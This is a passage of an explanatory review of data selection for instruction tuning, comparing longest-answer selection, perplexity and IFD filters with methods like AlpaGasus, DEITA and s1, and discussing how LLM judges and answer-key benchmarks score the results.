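# Simple heuristics versus elaborate data selection in instruction tuning: length, perplexity, model rewrites and the judges that score them

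## How instruction-tuning data are chosen and how the results are scored

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is the stage of training that turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, so a pretrained model given a question may continue with more questions, because the web is full of lists of questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example instructions paired with answers, so that it learns to answer. Developers usually follow SFT with stages that train on preferences between answers or on results that a program can check. Choosing the examples for SFT has become a research field of its own.

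Instruction-tuning examples are easy to produce in bulk but vary widely in quality, so data selection methods score the examples in a pool and train only on a chosen subset. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the problem as finding, within a given pool and a budget of *m* examples, the *m* examples that produce the best model after tuning. Solving this directly is infeasible because it would take a separate training run for every possible subset. Every method therefore uses a substitute score that is easier to compute, and researchers disagree about how elaborate that score has to be.

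### The loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. For an instruction *x* and an answer *y* of *N* tokens, the SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$L(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

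Each probability is conditional on the instruction and the answer so far. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, which makes the model give more probability to the answer in the data. The formula has no term for whether that answer is true, so training on a fluent mistake changes the weights just as training on a correct answer does. This is the most obvious reason to care about what goes into the training set.

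Perplexity, in the form that Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, give for an answer, is the exponential of the same average:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\big(L(y \mid x)\big)$$

Suppose an answer has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative natural logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their mean is about 1.04, so the perplexity is e to the power 1.04, or about 2.83. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens at every step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so a different model, or the same model after more training, gives the same text a different perplexity.

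### The pools

Most of the debate has relied on a few public datasets. The best known is Stanford's Alpaca-52k. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 human-written instruction–answer pairs and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 model to generate more in the same style. They ended up with 52,000 examples for under $500.

Evol-Instruct-70k descends from Alpaca. In *WizardLM* (2023), ChatGPT rewrites each of Alpaca's instructions using one of six prompts, picked at random. Five of the prompts make the instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint or more steps of reasoning, and the sixth asks for a new and rarer instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT then answers the new instruction. Four rounds produced 250,000 examples, and Evol-Instruct-70k is a sample of these. A result that holds on both Alpaca and Evol-Instruct has therefore held on two related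 pools, both with answers by OpenAI models.

Databricks, a software company, had its own staff write the 15,000 instructions and answers in Dolly-15k. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), Databricks's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, says this skews the data, since the sample is close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries, mostly men, with "very few doctors, very few musicians" among them.

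Developers tune real assistants on far more data than this, and later studies moved to pools of a million or more examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used two such pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat. OpenHermes 2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, mostly text generated by models. WildChat holds real conversations, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildChat*. They gave the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the chats, and gathered just over a million in about a year. By their count, the chatbot's replies average 441 tokens, compared with 65 for the answers in Alpaca and 91 for those in Dolly. The collection has kept growing, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyses the later WildChat-4.8M release, leaves out everything from September 2024 on because of huge spikes in activity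 that mostly does not look like conversation.

The last family of pools comes from Tulu, a series of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tulu 3* (2024) lists 23.3 million candidate prompts, of which 939,344 went into SFT. Nearly 22 million of the candidates come from a single synthetic mathematics set, and the developers kept only 50,000 of those. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sources behind the previous version, Tulu 2, without downsampling them, which gives a pool of 5.8 million examples. That pool is also badly unbalanced, but it resembles what a real developer starts from.

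### Three selection methods from 2023

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) chose their data largely by hand. They wanted 1,000 examples with varied instructions but answers in a consistent style, and took 750 from the web: 400 from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit board for short fiction. On Stack Exchange, they looked for high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and took the top answer if its score was at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were under 1,200 characters or over 4,096, were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They picked the Reddit stories by hand because upvotes there tend to go to jokes.

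Of the other 250 examples, the researchers wrote 200 and took 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, lightly editing some of them, though all 250 are usually described as the researchers' own. They based this approach on what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mainly teaches format and style, so a small, consistent set should be enough. People rated the answers of the resulting model, a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, as equal to or better than those of GPT-4 (the April 2023 version) in 43% of comparisons. The dataset is the field's standard example of careful curation, yet its selection rules included a minimum length, at least for the Stack Exchange part.

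*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rate the accuracy of the answer in every Alpaca example from 0 to 5 and explain the rating, then kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored 4.5 or more. With GPT-4 as the judge, a model tuned on these examples beat one tuned on all of Alpaca on four test sets, and also beat one tuned on 9,000 random examples. Three people compared larger versions of the filtered and full-data models on 160 prompts, giving the filtered model 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses.

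The filtered data's advantage over the full pool depended heavily on the cut-off. At 4.0, which kept 39,000 examples, the advantage disappeared on two of the four test sets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, models trained on the full pool scored higher than those trained on the filtered data at both model sizes, by 40.9 to 38.8 for the smaller.

DEITA, the method of Liu and colleagues, is the most elaborate of the three. It scores complexity, quality and diversity, and goes like this:

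1. For 2,000 Alpaca examples, ChatGPT rewrites the instruction five times, making it harder each time. It then ranks and scores all six versions side by side. (When ChatGPT sees examples one at a time it tends to give most of them similar marks.)
2. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters trains on those marks until it can predict a complexity score for any instruction.
3. A second scorer learns quality in the same way, from answers that ChatGPT has improved step by step.
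4. Every example in the pool gets its complexity score multiplied by its quality score, and the pool goes into order from highest to lowest.
5. Going down the list, the procedure adds an example only if it is not too close to anything already in the set. Closeness here is the cosine similarity between embeddings, the vectors that a model computes from texts, and it must be under 0.9. The procedure stops when it reaches the budget.

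The paper calls the quantity in the last step a distance, but the rule makes sense only if the quantity is a similarity. A conversation with several turns is scored by adding up the scores of its turns, so longer conversations tend to rank higher.

A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, after tuning on 6,000 examples that DEITA chose from a pool of 300,000. The same model scored 5.84 with randomly chosen examples and 5.61 with examples chosen by AlpaGasus-style grading, though cost limited that grading to 50,000 examples from the pool. It scored 4.29 with LIMA's dataset, which is one-sixth the size of DEITA's selection.

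All of this work is now dated, as are the models it used, with GPT-3.5 as the grader and LLaMA as the model being trained. In 2026 the 2023 methods serve as baselines. Han and Huang, for example, compare a newer method with DEITA and others at a budget of 10% of the pool. Judging by the *Tulu 3* recipe, selecting data for a working assistant largely means deciding how much to take from each source and testing the mixture with repeated training runs, before moving on to preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

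### Judges and answer keys

Most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers, so there is no simple way to score responses. Judge benchmarks therefore use another language model, the LLM judge, to score them.

AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, the judge picks the better of two answers, one from the tuned model and one from a reference model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins. The original version used text-davinci-003 as the reference, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo. The same sort of model can therefore score near 80% on one and in single figures on the other, so it is important to check which version a paper used. Arena-Hard works similarly but uses harder prompts from real users. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 reads a two-turn conversation on a subject such as writing, coding or mathematics and gives a mark from 1 to 10, without comparing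 the model to an opponent. Some papers also report a "winning score", calculated as (wins − losses) / number of prompts + 1, so a score of 1.0 is a draw.

Model judges are attractive because they are cheap and agree with people fairly well. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of annotators, giving half a point when only one of the two called a tie. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. The concern is that model judges have biases, such as a preference for long answers. They can also favour an answer because of its position, so Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. Length is harder to correct for. AlpacaEval now includes a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of what the result would be if both answers were equally long.

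Some benchmarks are scored with an answer key or a program instead of a judge's preference. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K has grade-school math word problems with numerical answers, and SQuAD has questions whose answers are phrases in a given passage. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as writing a minimum number of words.

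Scoring against an answer key can also go wrong, because a program that looks for answers in a set format can mark a correct answer wrong. *Tulu 3* attributes many of the lowest scores in its comparisons to models that missed the required format or repeated themselves. One small model in those comparisons, Magpie 8B, has the best AlpacaEval score in its size class, 49.0, but scores 5.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems where no other model in the class scores below 29. Some of that gap is presumably due to weaker mathematics and some to formatting, but the scores alone do not separate the two.

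The choice of test can reverse a ranking of data selection methods. Ivison and colleagues used each of several methods to select 10,000 examples from a pool of 200,000. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which compares a model's loss on an answer with and without the instruction, gave the best AlpacaEval result of all the methods, 45.9, and the worst SQuAD result, 57.9. A random sample scored 18.4 on AlpacaEval and 83.5 on SQuAD. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2025) compared AlpacaEval win rates with IFEval accuracy across four selection methods and found at best a weak correlation.

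### The puzzle

Given all this machinery, one would expect the careful methods to win comfortably. Often they don't.

DEITA's results were an early sign that selecting data by length can work nearly as well as using a trained quality scorer. On the weaker of two pools, Liu and colleagues selected the 6,000 longest answers, and the tuned model scored 5.65 on MT-Bench. Selecting with their trained scorer, which relied on ChatGPT rewrites and a 7-billion-parameter model, gave 5.67. Both clearly beat random selection, which gave 4.93. On the better pool, the trained scorer gave 6.19, compared with 5.94 for length and 5.84 for random selection.

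Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, then selected data by length alone. They tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With either GPT-4 or PaLM-2 as the judge, this model beat both a version tuned on LIMA's data and one tuned on the 1,000 examples that GPT-3.5 graded highest. GPT-3.5 had given most of the long examples a 3.5, well under the AlpaGasus cut-off.

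Random selection is also hard to beat. Diddee and Ippolito ran four selection methods on four pools and found that none consistently beat a random sample across their benchmarks, although DEITA did so on AlpacaEval. Xia and colleagues found much the same on their million-example pools for methods in which the model scores its own training data.

When a simple rule works as well as an elaborate selection method, there are two obvious explanations, which are hard to distinguish. The elaborate method's scores may measure little that matters for tuning, or the tests, especially those that use a judge, may reward something that the simple rule supplies just as well.

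## Keeping the longest answers

Selecting by length takes a line or two of code. The code counts the tokens in every answer in the pool, sorts the examples from longest to shortest, and keeps the top 1,000. It doesn't consider the length of the instruction or check whether the answer is right.

Two studies from 2024 tested the rule. Zhao and colleagues got the idea from the fact that LIMA's examples are much longer than Alpaca's, and from earlier findings that preference training mostly makes a model's answers longer. Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, started from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. If so, the best examples are those written in a style people like, and Shen took detail to be a large part of that.

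### Results against curated and graded data

Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 examples per training set to match LIMA. From both Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, they selected one set with the longest answers and another with the highest grades from GPT-3.5, following the AlpaGasus method. They tuned a base model on each set and collected the tuned models' answers to 1,030 instructions from five test sets. GPT-4 scored each answer in a competing pair from 1 to 10, with the pair presented in both orders and ties allowed.

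With Llama-2-7B, the model tuned on Alpaca's longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model, its strongest rival, and lost 28.3%. On Evol-Instruct, the longest answers had only a small lead over answers chosen by a grader, perhaps because the pool is better and a grader can find good examples in it.

This is a strange result if GPT-3.5's grades measure quality, because GPT-3.5 had given most of the long Alpaca answers only 3.5 out of 5. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 gives high scores for different features when it grades training data than when it judges a model's answers. The wording of the prompts may partly explain this. The AlpaGasus prompt for grading training data lists accuracy as the only criterion. The prompt for judging answers, which both 2024 studies also took from AlpaGasus, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. A long answer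 with a mistake can therefore get a low grade as training data but still score well when judged as a model's answer.

Results on standard benchmarks are more mixed. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates (in %) and MT-Bench scores (out of 10). The data pool is Alpaca in every row except the second.

| Test and base model | Longest 1,000 | Highest-graded 1,000 | LIMA | Full pool |
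|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 2.69 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-7B, Evol-Instruct pool | 4.09 | 4.32 | 2.74 | 3.44 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-2-13B | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.64 | 3.90 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B | 7.13 | 4.91 | 6.76 | 3.42 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B | 3.96 | 3.63 | 3.95 | 3.74 |
| MT-Bench, Llama-2-13B | 5.32 | 4.70 | 5.18 | 5.40 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral-7B | 5.80 | 6.06 | 6.18 | 5.35 |

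The longest answers come first in only three of the seven rows. They lose to the graded examples on Evol-Instruct, to LIMA on AlpacaEval with Llama-2-13B, and to both on MT-Bench with Mistral. But many of the gaps are tiny in either direction. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so the 0.23-point deficit on Evol-Instruct amounts to about two of them, and the 0.42-point lead over LIMA in the first row amounts to three or four. Choosing by length seems roughly level with the careful methods here, and it beats the full pool fairly reliably.

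Even that comparison is confounded by differences in training. Zhao and colleagues followed the recipes of earlier papers, so they made 15 passes over each set of 1,000 examples but only three over a full pool (five with Llama-2-13B). They also limited each example to 2,048 tokens in the sets of 1,000 and 512 in the full pool. The comparison with LIMA doesn't have this problem, because the sets of 1,000 all shared a recipe for any one base model.

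Whether Alpaca's longest answers beat LIMA can depend on the training recipe. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, repeated the comparison under 16 recipes, combining two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. GPT-4o was the judge. For Llama-2-7B, they name five recipes under which the longest answers win and two under which LIMA wins, so a researcher who picked a recipe without much thought could have reported either result. The recipes that produced the best models used 15 passes, and under those Moon and colleagues think the longest answers are arguably ahead, as Zhao and colleagues found.

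### Three pools and the shortest answers

Shen tested the rule on Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and the human-written Dolly. He compared it with using the full pool, sampling at random, selecting by ChatGPT grades, and a diversity method that sorts instructions into 100 clusters and draws equally from each. Every run trained Llama-2-7B for three passes over the data. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and an answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times.

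Shen reports winning scores, which run from 0 (every comparison lost) to 2 (every comparison won), with 1 meaning equal wins and losses. On one test set, the model tuned on Alpaca's longest 1,000 answers had 151 wins, 36 ties and 65 losses against the model tuned on all of Alpaca, which gives a score of (151 − 65) / 252 + 1, or 1.34. Over all five test sets, the score was 1.45. Zhao and colleagues' result against LIMA would be 1.18 on the same scale.

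The other selection rules did worse than keeping the longest answers. Against the full Alpaca pool, the 1,000 highest-graded examples scored 1.19 and the diverse set scored 1.02. On Dolly, the longest 1,000 scored 1.14, while the graded set (0.78) and the diverse set (0.91) both did worse than the full pool.

On Evol-Instruct, the model trained on the 1,000 longest answers also lost to the model trained on the full pool. Keeping the longest answers won, with a score of 1.19, only when Shen raised the budget to 4,200 examples, or 6% of the pool. In Zhao and colleagues' study, however, a model trained on the longest 1,000 from the same pool did beat the one trained on the full pool. Shen's 1,000-example model may not have trained for long enough. Both studies used batches of 128 examples, so Shen's three passes over 1,000 examples come to about 23 updates of the model's weights, compared with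 about 98 for three passes over 4,200 examples and about 117 for Zhao and colleagues' 15 passes over 1,000.

Shen also tried the reverse rule, keeping the shortest answers. Models tuned on them scored between 0.15 and 0.21 against models tuned on the full pools, meaning they lost nearly every comparison. This shows little more than that a model trained on answers of a few words is a poor assistant.

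Random samples are a more useful baseline. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, with Google's PaLM-2 as the judge, a model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest answers beat one tuned on 1,000 random Alpaca answers by 72.1% to 9.9%. On Evol-Instruct the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. Alpaca's answers are very short on average, and a model tuned on all of Alpaca writes shorter answers than one tuned on all of Evol-Instruct. So keeping the longest answers seems to help most when many answers in the pool are too short.

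### How far the length controls go

A model tuned on long answers produces long answers, and model judges tend to give those higher scores. On AlpacaEval, the Llama-2-7B model tuned on Alpaca's longest answers averaged 1,810 characters per answer, compared with 586 for the model tuned on all of Alpaca. Keeping the longest answers might therefore win by exploiting the judge, and both studies tried to rule this out in several ways.

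Answer length alone does not explain which model the judge prefers. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the thousand longest in Alpaca, yet Llama-2-7B models trained on the two sets write answers of similar length on the five test sets. The LIMA model still loses. With Mistral, the LIMA model writes longer answers on AlpacaEval, 1,197 characters against 937, but has the lower win rate.

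Zhao and colleagues then forced the rival models to write more by blocking the special token that ends an answer until the model had written 150 tokens. The models tuned on full Alpaca and on the graded examples now wrote about as much as the long-answer model, but GPT-4 and PaLM-2 both still preferred the long-answer model. However, a model that would have stopped after 60 tokens has to add another 90, and the added text is unlikely to be good. The test shows that the judges weren't just counting tokens, but it can't rule out that they prefer a detailed answer to a brief one that is just as correct.

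Raising the cap on answer length has the same weakness. When Zhao and colleagues doubled it to 4,096 tokens, the long-answer model's average went from 1,810 to 2,290 characters and its win rate fell from 3.16% to 3.11%. All the extra text came from answers that had reached the old cap, and an answer of over 2,000 tokens from a small model is probably repetitive.

A gentler control is to ask the models for a different length. Zhao and colleagues prompted the competing models to write a certain number of paragraphs and, where necessary, prompted the long-answer model to "answer in as few words as possible". The long-answer model then averaged 184 tokens against 197 for the full-Alpaca model, and 158 against 143 for the model tuned on graded examples. It won both comparisons with both judges. This is probably the most convincing of the controls, because every model ends its answers where it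 normally would. However, the prompts worked only with Mistral, and the test did not include LIMA, the strongest competitor.

PaLM-2, the second judge, agrees with GPT-4, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of GPT-4. But their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, and both judges could easily be biased toward longer answers.

Human raters, like machine judges, preferred the long-answer model. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human preferences on 100 instructions, and the long-answer model won 71.0% of them against the model tuned on all of Alpaca. However, that opponent was one of the weaker models in the study, and although the raters were told to ignore length and an engaging tone, length may still have influenced them.

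Shen gave GPT-4 a similar instruction in a revised prompt, which dropped "level of details" from the criteria and told GPT-4 not to let length influence its evaluation. The new verdicts matched the old ones 94.17% of the time, which Shen takes as a sign that the evaluation does not depend on the prompt. That is right, but the verdicts would also hardly change if GPT-4 has a bias that instructions don't remove.

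As a last control, Shen sampled 50 of the long-answer model's 151 wins over full Alpaca and checked GPT-4's reasons by hand. In four cases, the winning answer was worse and GPT-4 had preferred it for its detail. Shen treats this as an 8% error rate and calls the judge reliable. In 33 other cases, both answers followed the instruction about equally well, GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, and Shen agreed that the detail made it more helpful.

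Those 33 cases matter more than the four errors. If the sample is typical, about 100 of the 151 wins came down to extra detail. A reader who didn't care for the detail and called these ties would have counted about 51 wins and 65 losses. (Some of the losses may have come down to detail as well, but Shen did not inspect them.)

In one of Shen's examples, which answer is better depends largely on taste. The instruction is to put the magazine *Inc.* into one of several listed categories. The full-Alpaca model answers "Business News", and GPT-4 gives it 7 out of 10. The long-answer model writes a paragraph about the magazine's subjects and circulation without picking a category, and gets a 9. According to GPT-4's explanation, the extra information was not requested but counts in the answer's favour. Shen presents this as a case where people also prefer the longer answer, but plenty of people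 would not.

### Scores without a judge

Shen averaged scores on seven benchmarks that have answer keys and so need no judge. The model tuned on Alpaca's longest 1,000 answers scored 49.9, compared with 48.1 for the graded 1,000, 47.9 for a random 1,000 and 46.2 for the full pool. The base model scored 47.4 with no tuning, so tuning on the full pool lowered the score. On Dolly, the longest answers also beat a random sample, 50.5 to 47.9. On Evol-Instruct, the longest answers did no better than random ones (49.2 against 49.3), and the graded set scored highest at 50.2.

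Most of the longest answers' lead over random selection on Alpaca and Dolly comes from two of the seven tests, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In both, the model writes out its working before it answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, the long-answer models score 41.3 with Alpaca and 40.3 with Dolly, barely above the untuned base model's 39.6. The models trained on random samples fall below it, at 35.2 and 32.1. Training on mostly brief answers seems to make a model worse at working through a problem, and long answers appear to avoid this harm more than they add ability. Knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changes, with both the base model and the model trained on Alpaca's longest answers scoring 45.7.

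Keeping the longest answers did less well on Zhao and colleagues' tests with answer keys. Training on LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 53.1 to 55.9, while Alpaca's longest answers and the graded examples each added only about a point.

### Why long answers might help

Long answers may help because they contain more to learn from. A budget of 1,000 examples doesn't limit the amount of text, so choosing the longest answers gives more training tokens than a random sample of the same size. LIMA is evidence against this explanation, since it has more than twice as much answer text as the longest 1,000 but loses the head-to-head comparison on Llama-2-7B. Zhao and colleagues also argue that long answers are harder to fit, which should push the model to learn the style instead of memorising the answers. They found that the training loss fell more slowly on the longest 1,000 than on random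 or short ones, which fits this argument, although noisy text would also be hard to fit.

The same worry applies to elaborate methods, which may pick long examples without being designed to. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) compared three ways of representing examples to match them to a target task. The two that use embeddings chose longer sequences than the one that uses gradients, and the paper gives this as a possible reason for their good results at larger budgets. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects image-text training data, includes a baseline to check whether its gains come simply from choosing samples with more tokens, a sensible precaution for any selection method.

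Shen attributes the benefit of long answers to their style. A model has already learned in pretraining that Paris is the capital of France, so training it on an example that states this fact adds very little. Training on a full, well-organised answer teaches it to explain things the way people like. The 33 hand-checked cases support this explanation, since the long-answer model won them on detail rather than correctness. But Shen did not separate style from length, for example by comparing long answers in different styles.

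Keeping the longest answers also changes the mix of instructions, because some requests naturally get longer answers. Shen counted the verbs in the instructions for Alpaca's longest 1,000 answers, and four of them ("write", "generate", "create" and "compose") made up 70%. The model therefore gets a lot of practice at composition, which is also common in open-ended tests scored by a judge. Neither study kept the mix of instructions fixed on Alpaca and varied only the length of the answers, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from long answers and how much from writing tasks.

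### Newer models and other subjects

Later papers mostly use the rule as a baseline, and it has held up well on general instructions. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) tests it on a version of Alpaca with answers by GPT-4, keeping 5% of the 52,000 examples. The paper's own method, also called T-SHIRT, refines IFD by counting only the tokens whose probability changes most when the model sees the instruction, and favours examples whose score stays stable under small changes. The table gives the average over eight benchmarks, six scored against answer keys and two by a judge.

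| Selection method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| Longest | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| T-SHIRT (better of two versions) | 47.7 | 57.6 |

Selecting the longest answers scores level with IFD, ahead of DEITA and a little under a point behind the new method. It also gave both models their highest AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. Fu and colleagues used the length-controlled win rate, which the 2024 studies did not, so this is good evidence that the rule's success with judges is not purely due to their preference for longer responses.

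The lead over random selection in this table is less solid than it looks, because with Qwen 6.4 of the 7.2 points come from GSM8K alone. On that test the random sample scored 33.1, the longest answers 84.6 and the full pool 77.1. A drop that large in one model seems more like a problem with the format of its answers than a loss of arithmetic ability.

The rule does much worse in some specialised subjects. In *InstructDiff*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 10% of the examples (20% for code) from pools of 10,000 covering general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and code. Their own method, also called InstructDiff, compares a base model's uncertainty about an answer with that of a lightly tuned copy. The scores are averages over each subject's benchmarks, so they are comparable only within a row.

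| Subject | No tuning | Random | Longest | Full pool | InstructDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 0.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Mathematics | 12.6 | 25.8 | 18.8 | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Medical questions | 47.9 | 46.8 | 38.9 | 53.1 | 56.4 |
| Code | 39.6 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.0 | 45.1 |

Selecting the longest answers works nearly as well as InstructDiff on general instructions, the only category that a judge scores. In mathematics, it does worse than every other selection method that Su and colleagues tried, and on medical questions it leaves the model worse than it was before tuning. But it does well on code, which is also scored without a judge. The longest worked solutions may be long because the problem was unusual or the solution was clumsy, though Su and colleagues did not test this.

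### Reasoning traces

For reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long working, or trace, before answering, the length rule instead selects the longest traces. It is still a standard baseline, and *DeGMatch* (October 2026), a paper on selecting reasoning data, ranks examples by the number of tokens in the whole training sequence.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test. They collected 59,000 questions, most of them mathematical, and had a Gemini model write a trace and an answer for each. They then tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different sets of 1,000. Their own set, s1K, includes 384 examples from sources they already trusted. The rest are questions that neither of two Qwen models could solve, spread across 50 subject areas, with longer traces favoured within each area. The other sets were chosen at random, spread evenly across subjects, or made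 up of the examples with the longest traces. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reprints the comparison. The scores are percentages on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH500 (500 competition problems of varying difficulty) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions).

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Diverse 1,000 | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
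| Longest 1,000 | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1K | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that selection needs quality, difficulty and diversity together. Their results support this only moderately. On AIME, s1K beats the longest traces by five problems out of 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 36.7 points in s1K's favour to zero. The longest traces score slightly lower than s1K on MATH500, a statistically clear difference. They have the best score of all on GPQA, though the interval for their difference from s1K includes zero. The selection of s1K also favours long traces, so the experiment compares length alone with length plus other filters. Those filters did not include correctness, and a grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K to be right.

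Muennighoff and colleagues used length as a sign that a problem is difficult. Si Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Is More Important Than Difficult for Training Reasoning Models*, tried to separate the two. They joined pairs of unrelated problems into single examples, which doubles the length of the trace without making either problem harder, and compared these with single difficult problems whose traces were about as long. The 32-billion-parameter models trained on the two sets both scored 33.3% on AIME.

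A second experiment varied the length of the traces while holding difficulty constant, with 300 examples in each set. As the traces grew from 1,500 tokens to 12,000, accuracy rose from 87.6% to nearly 93% on MATH500 and from 56.9% to over 63% on GPQA. But the longest set contains eight times as much text as the shortest, so the gain could come from longer chains of reasoning or just from more training tokens. Separating the two would require comparing sets with the same total number of tokens.

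*Z1* (2025), which trains models on reasoning about code, found that selecting the longest traces also made the resulting model reason for longer when tested. Its average thinking time was 1,617, compared with 1,236 for a model tuned on 16,000 random examples, which had the lowest scores in the comparison. For reasoning models, some of the benefit of long training examples may therefore come from the extra computation the model does on each problem at test time.

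## Filtering by perplexity

Perplexity is nearly as easy to compute as length, because it requires only one forward pass of a pretrained model over each answer in the pool, with no training. Unlike a token count, it also reflects how well that model already predicts the answer. It is less clear how to use the score, because researchers have variously recommended keeping the examples with the highest, middle or lowest perplexity. All of these rules are called "perplexity filters".

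The argument for keeping the least predictable examples is that a model learns little from text it already predicts well. If it gives a token a probability of 0.99, its loss on that token is about 0.01, and training on it barely changes the weights. When the training set is small, an answer made of such tokens takes the place of a surprising one that should teach the model more. But garbled text, typing errors and answers to the wrong question are surprising too.

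Keeping only examples with mid-range perplexity is meant to remove both the trivial and the noisy ones. But the score doesn't indicate where difficulty ends and noise begins, so the cutoffs are guesses.

The argument for keeping the most predictable examples, those with the lowest loss, resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis. If SFT only has to teach a model how to answer, familiar text can do this with small adjustments that leave the rest of the model unchanged.

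All of these arguments are plausible, so only experiments can choose between them, and the experiments disagree.

### Instruction-following difficulty

Some answers are hard to predict whatever the instruction was, for example because they contain unusual names. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, tried to separate this from the difficulty of following the instruction. Their score, IFD, divides the model's average loss on the answer given the instruction by its loss on the answer alone:

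$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{L(y \mid x)}{L(y)}$$

The four-token answer used earlier to illustrate perplexity had an average loss of 1.04 given its instruction. If its loss without the instruction is 1.30, its IFD is 1.04 / 1.30, or 0.80, so the instruction removed a fifth of the loss. A score near 1 means that the instruction hardly helped, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of difficulty. A score above 1 means that the instruction made the answer harder to predict. They assume that the instruction and answer don't belong together in that case and discard the pair, then keep the highest-scoring pairs that remain. Selecting by IFD is therefore a refined version of keeping the least predictable examples, with a cut-off to remove some of the noise. In 2026, Han and Huang still use IFD, alongside plain perplexity, to measure difficulty.

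A high IFD can also simply mean that the instruction is open-ended. "Write a story" leaves almost everything about the answer open, so it can't reduce the loss much, however good the model is. IFD therefore probably selects many open-ended requests, which are also common in tests that use a judge.

To give the model some exposure to instructions before scoring, Li and colleagues sorted Alpaca's instructions into 100 clusters and trained it for one pass on ten examples from each. They used the resulting model to score the whole pool, then tuned a fresh LLaMA-7B on the top 5%.

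With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat the original Alpaca model, which was trained on the full dataset. Three people who compared the two on 100 instructions gave it 49 wins, 25 ties and 26 losses. Models tuned on random samples of 5% to 15% all did worse than the original Alpaca model, and models tuned on the examples with the lowest IFD did worst. The benefit was much smaller on Evol-Instruct, where the model tuned on the top 10% had 37 wins, 32 ties and 31 losses against the model tuned on the full pool.

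MMLU scores fell from 41.7 to 36.5 with Alpaca and from 37.8 to 33.1 with Evol-Instruct. AlpaGasus had the same weakness. On Alpaca, the average over four tests with answer keys still rose by about two points, but only because of an 11-point gain on ARC, a set of school science questions.

### Scoring with a smaller model

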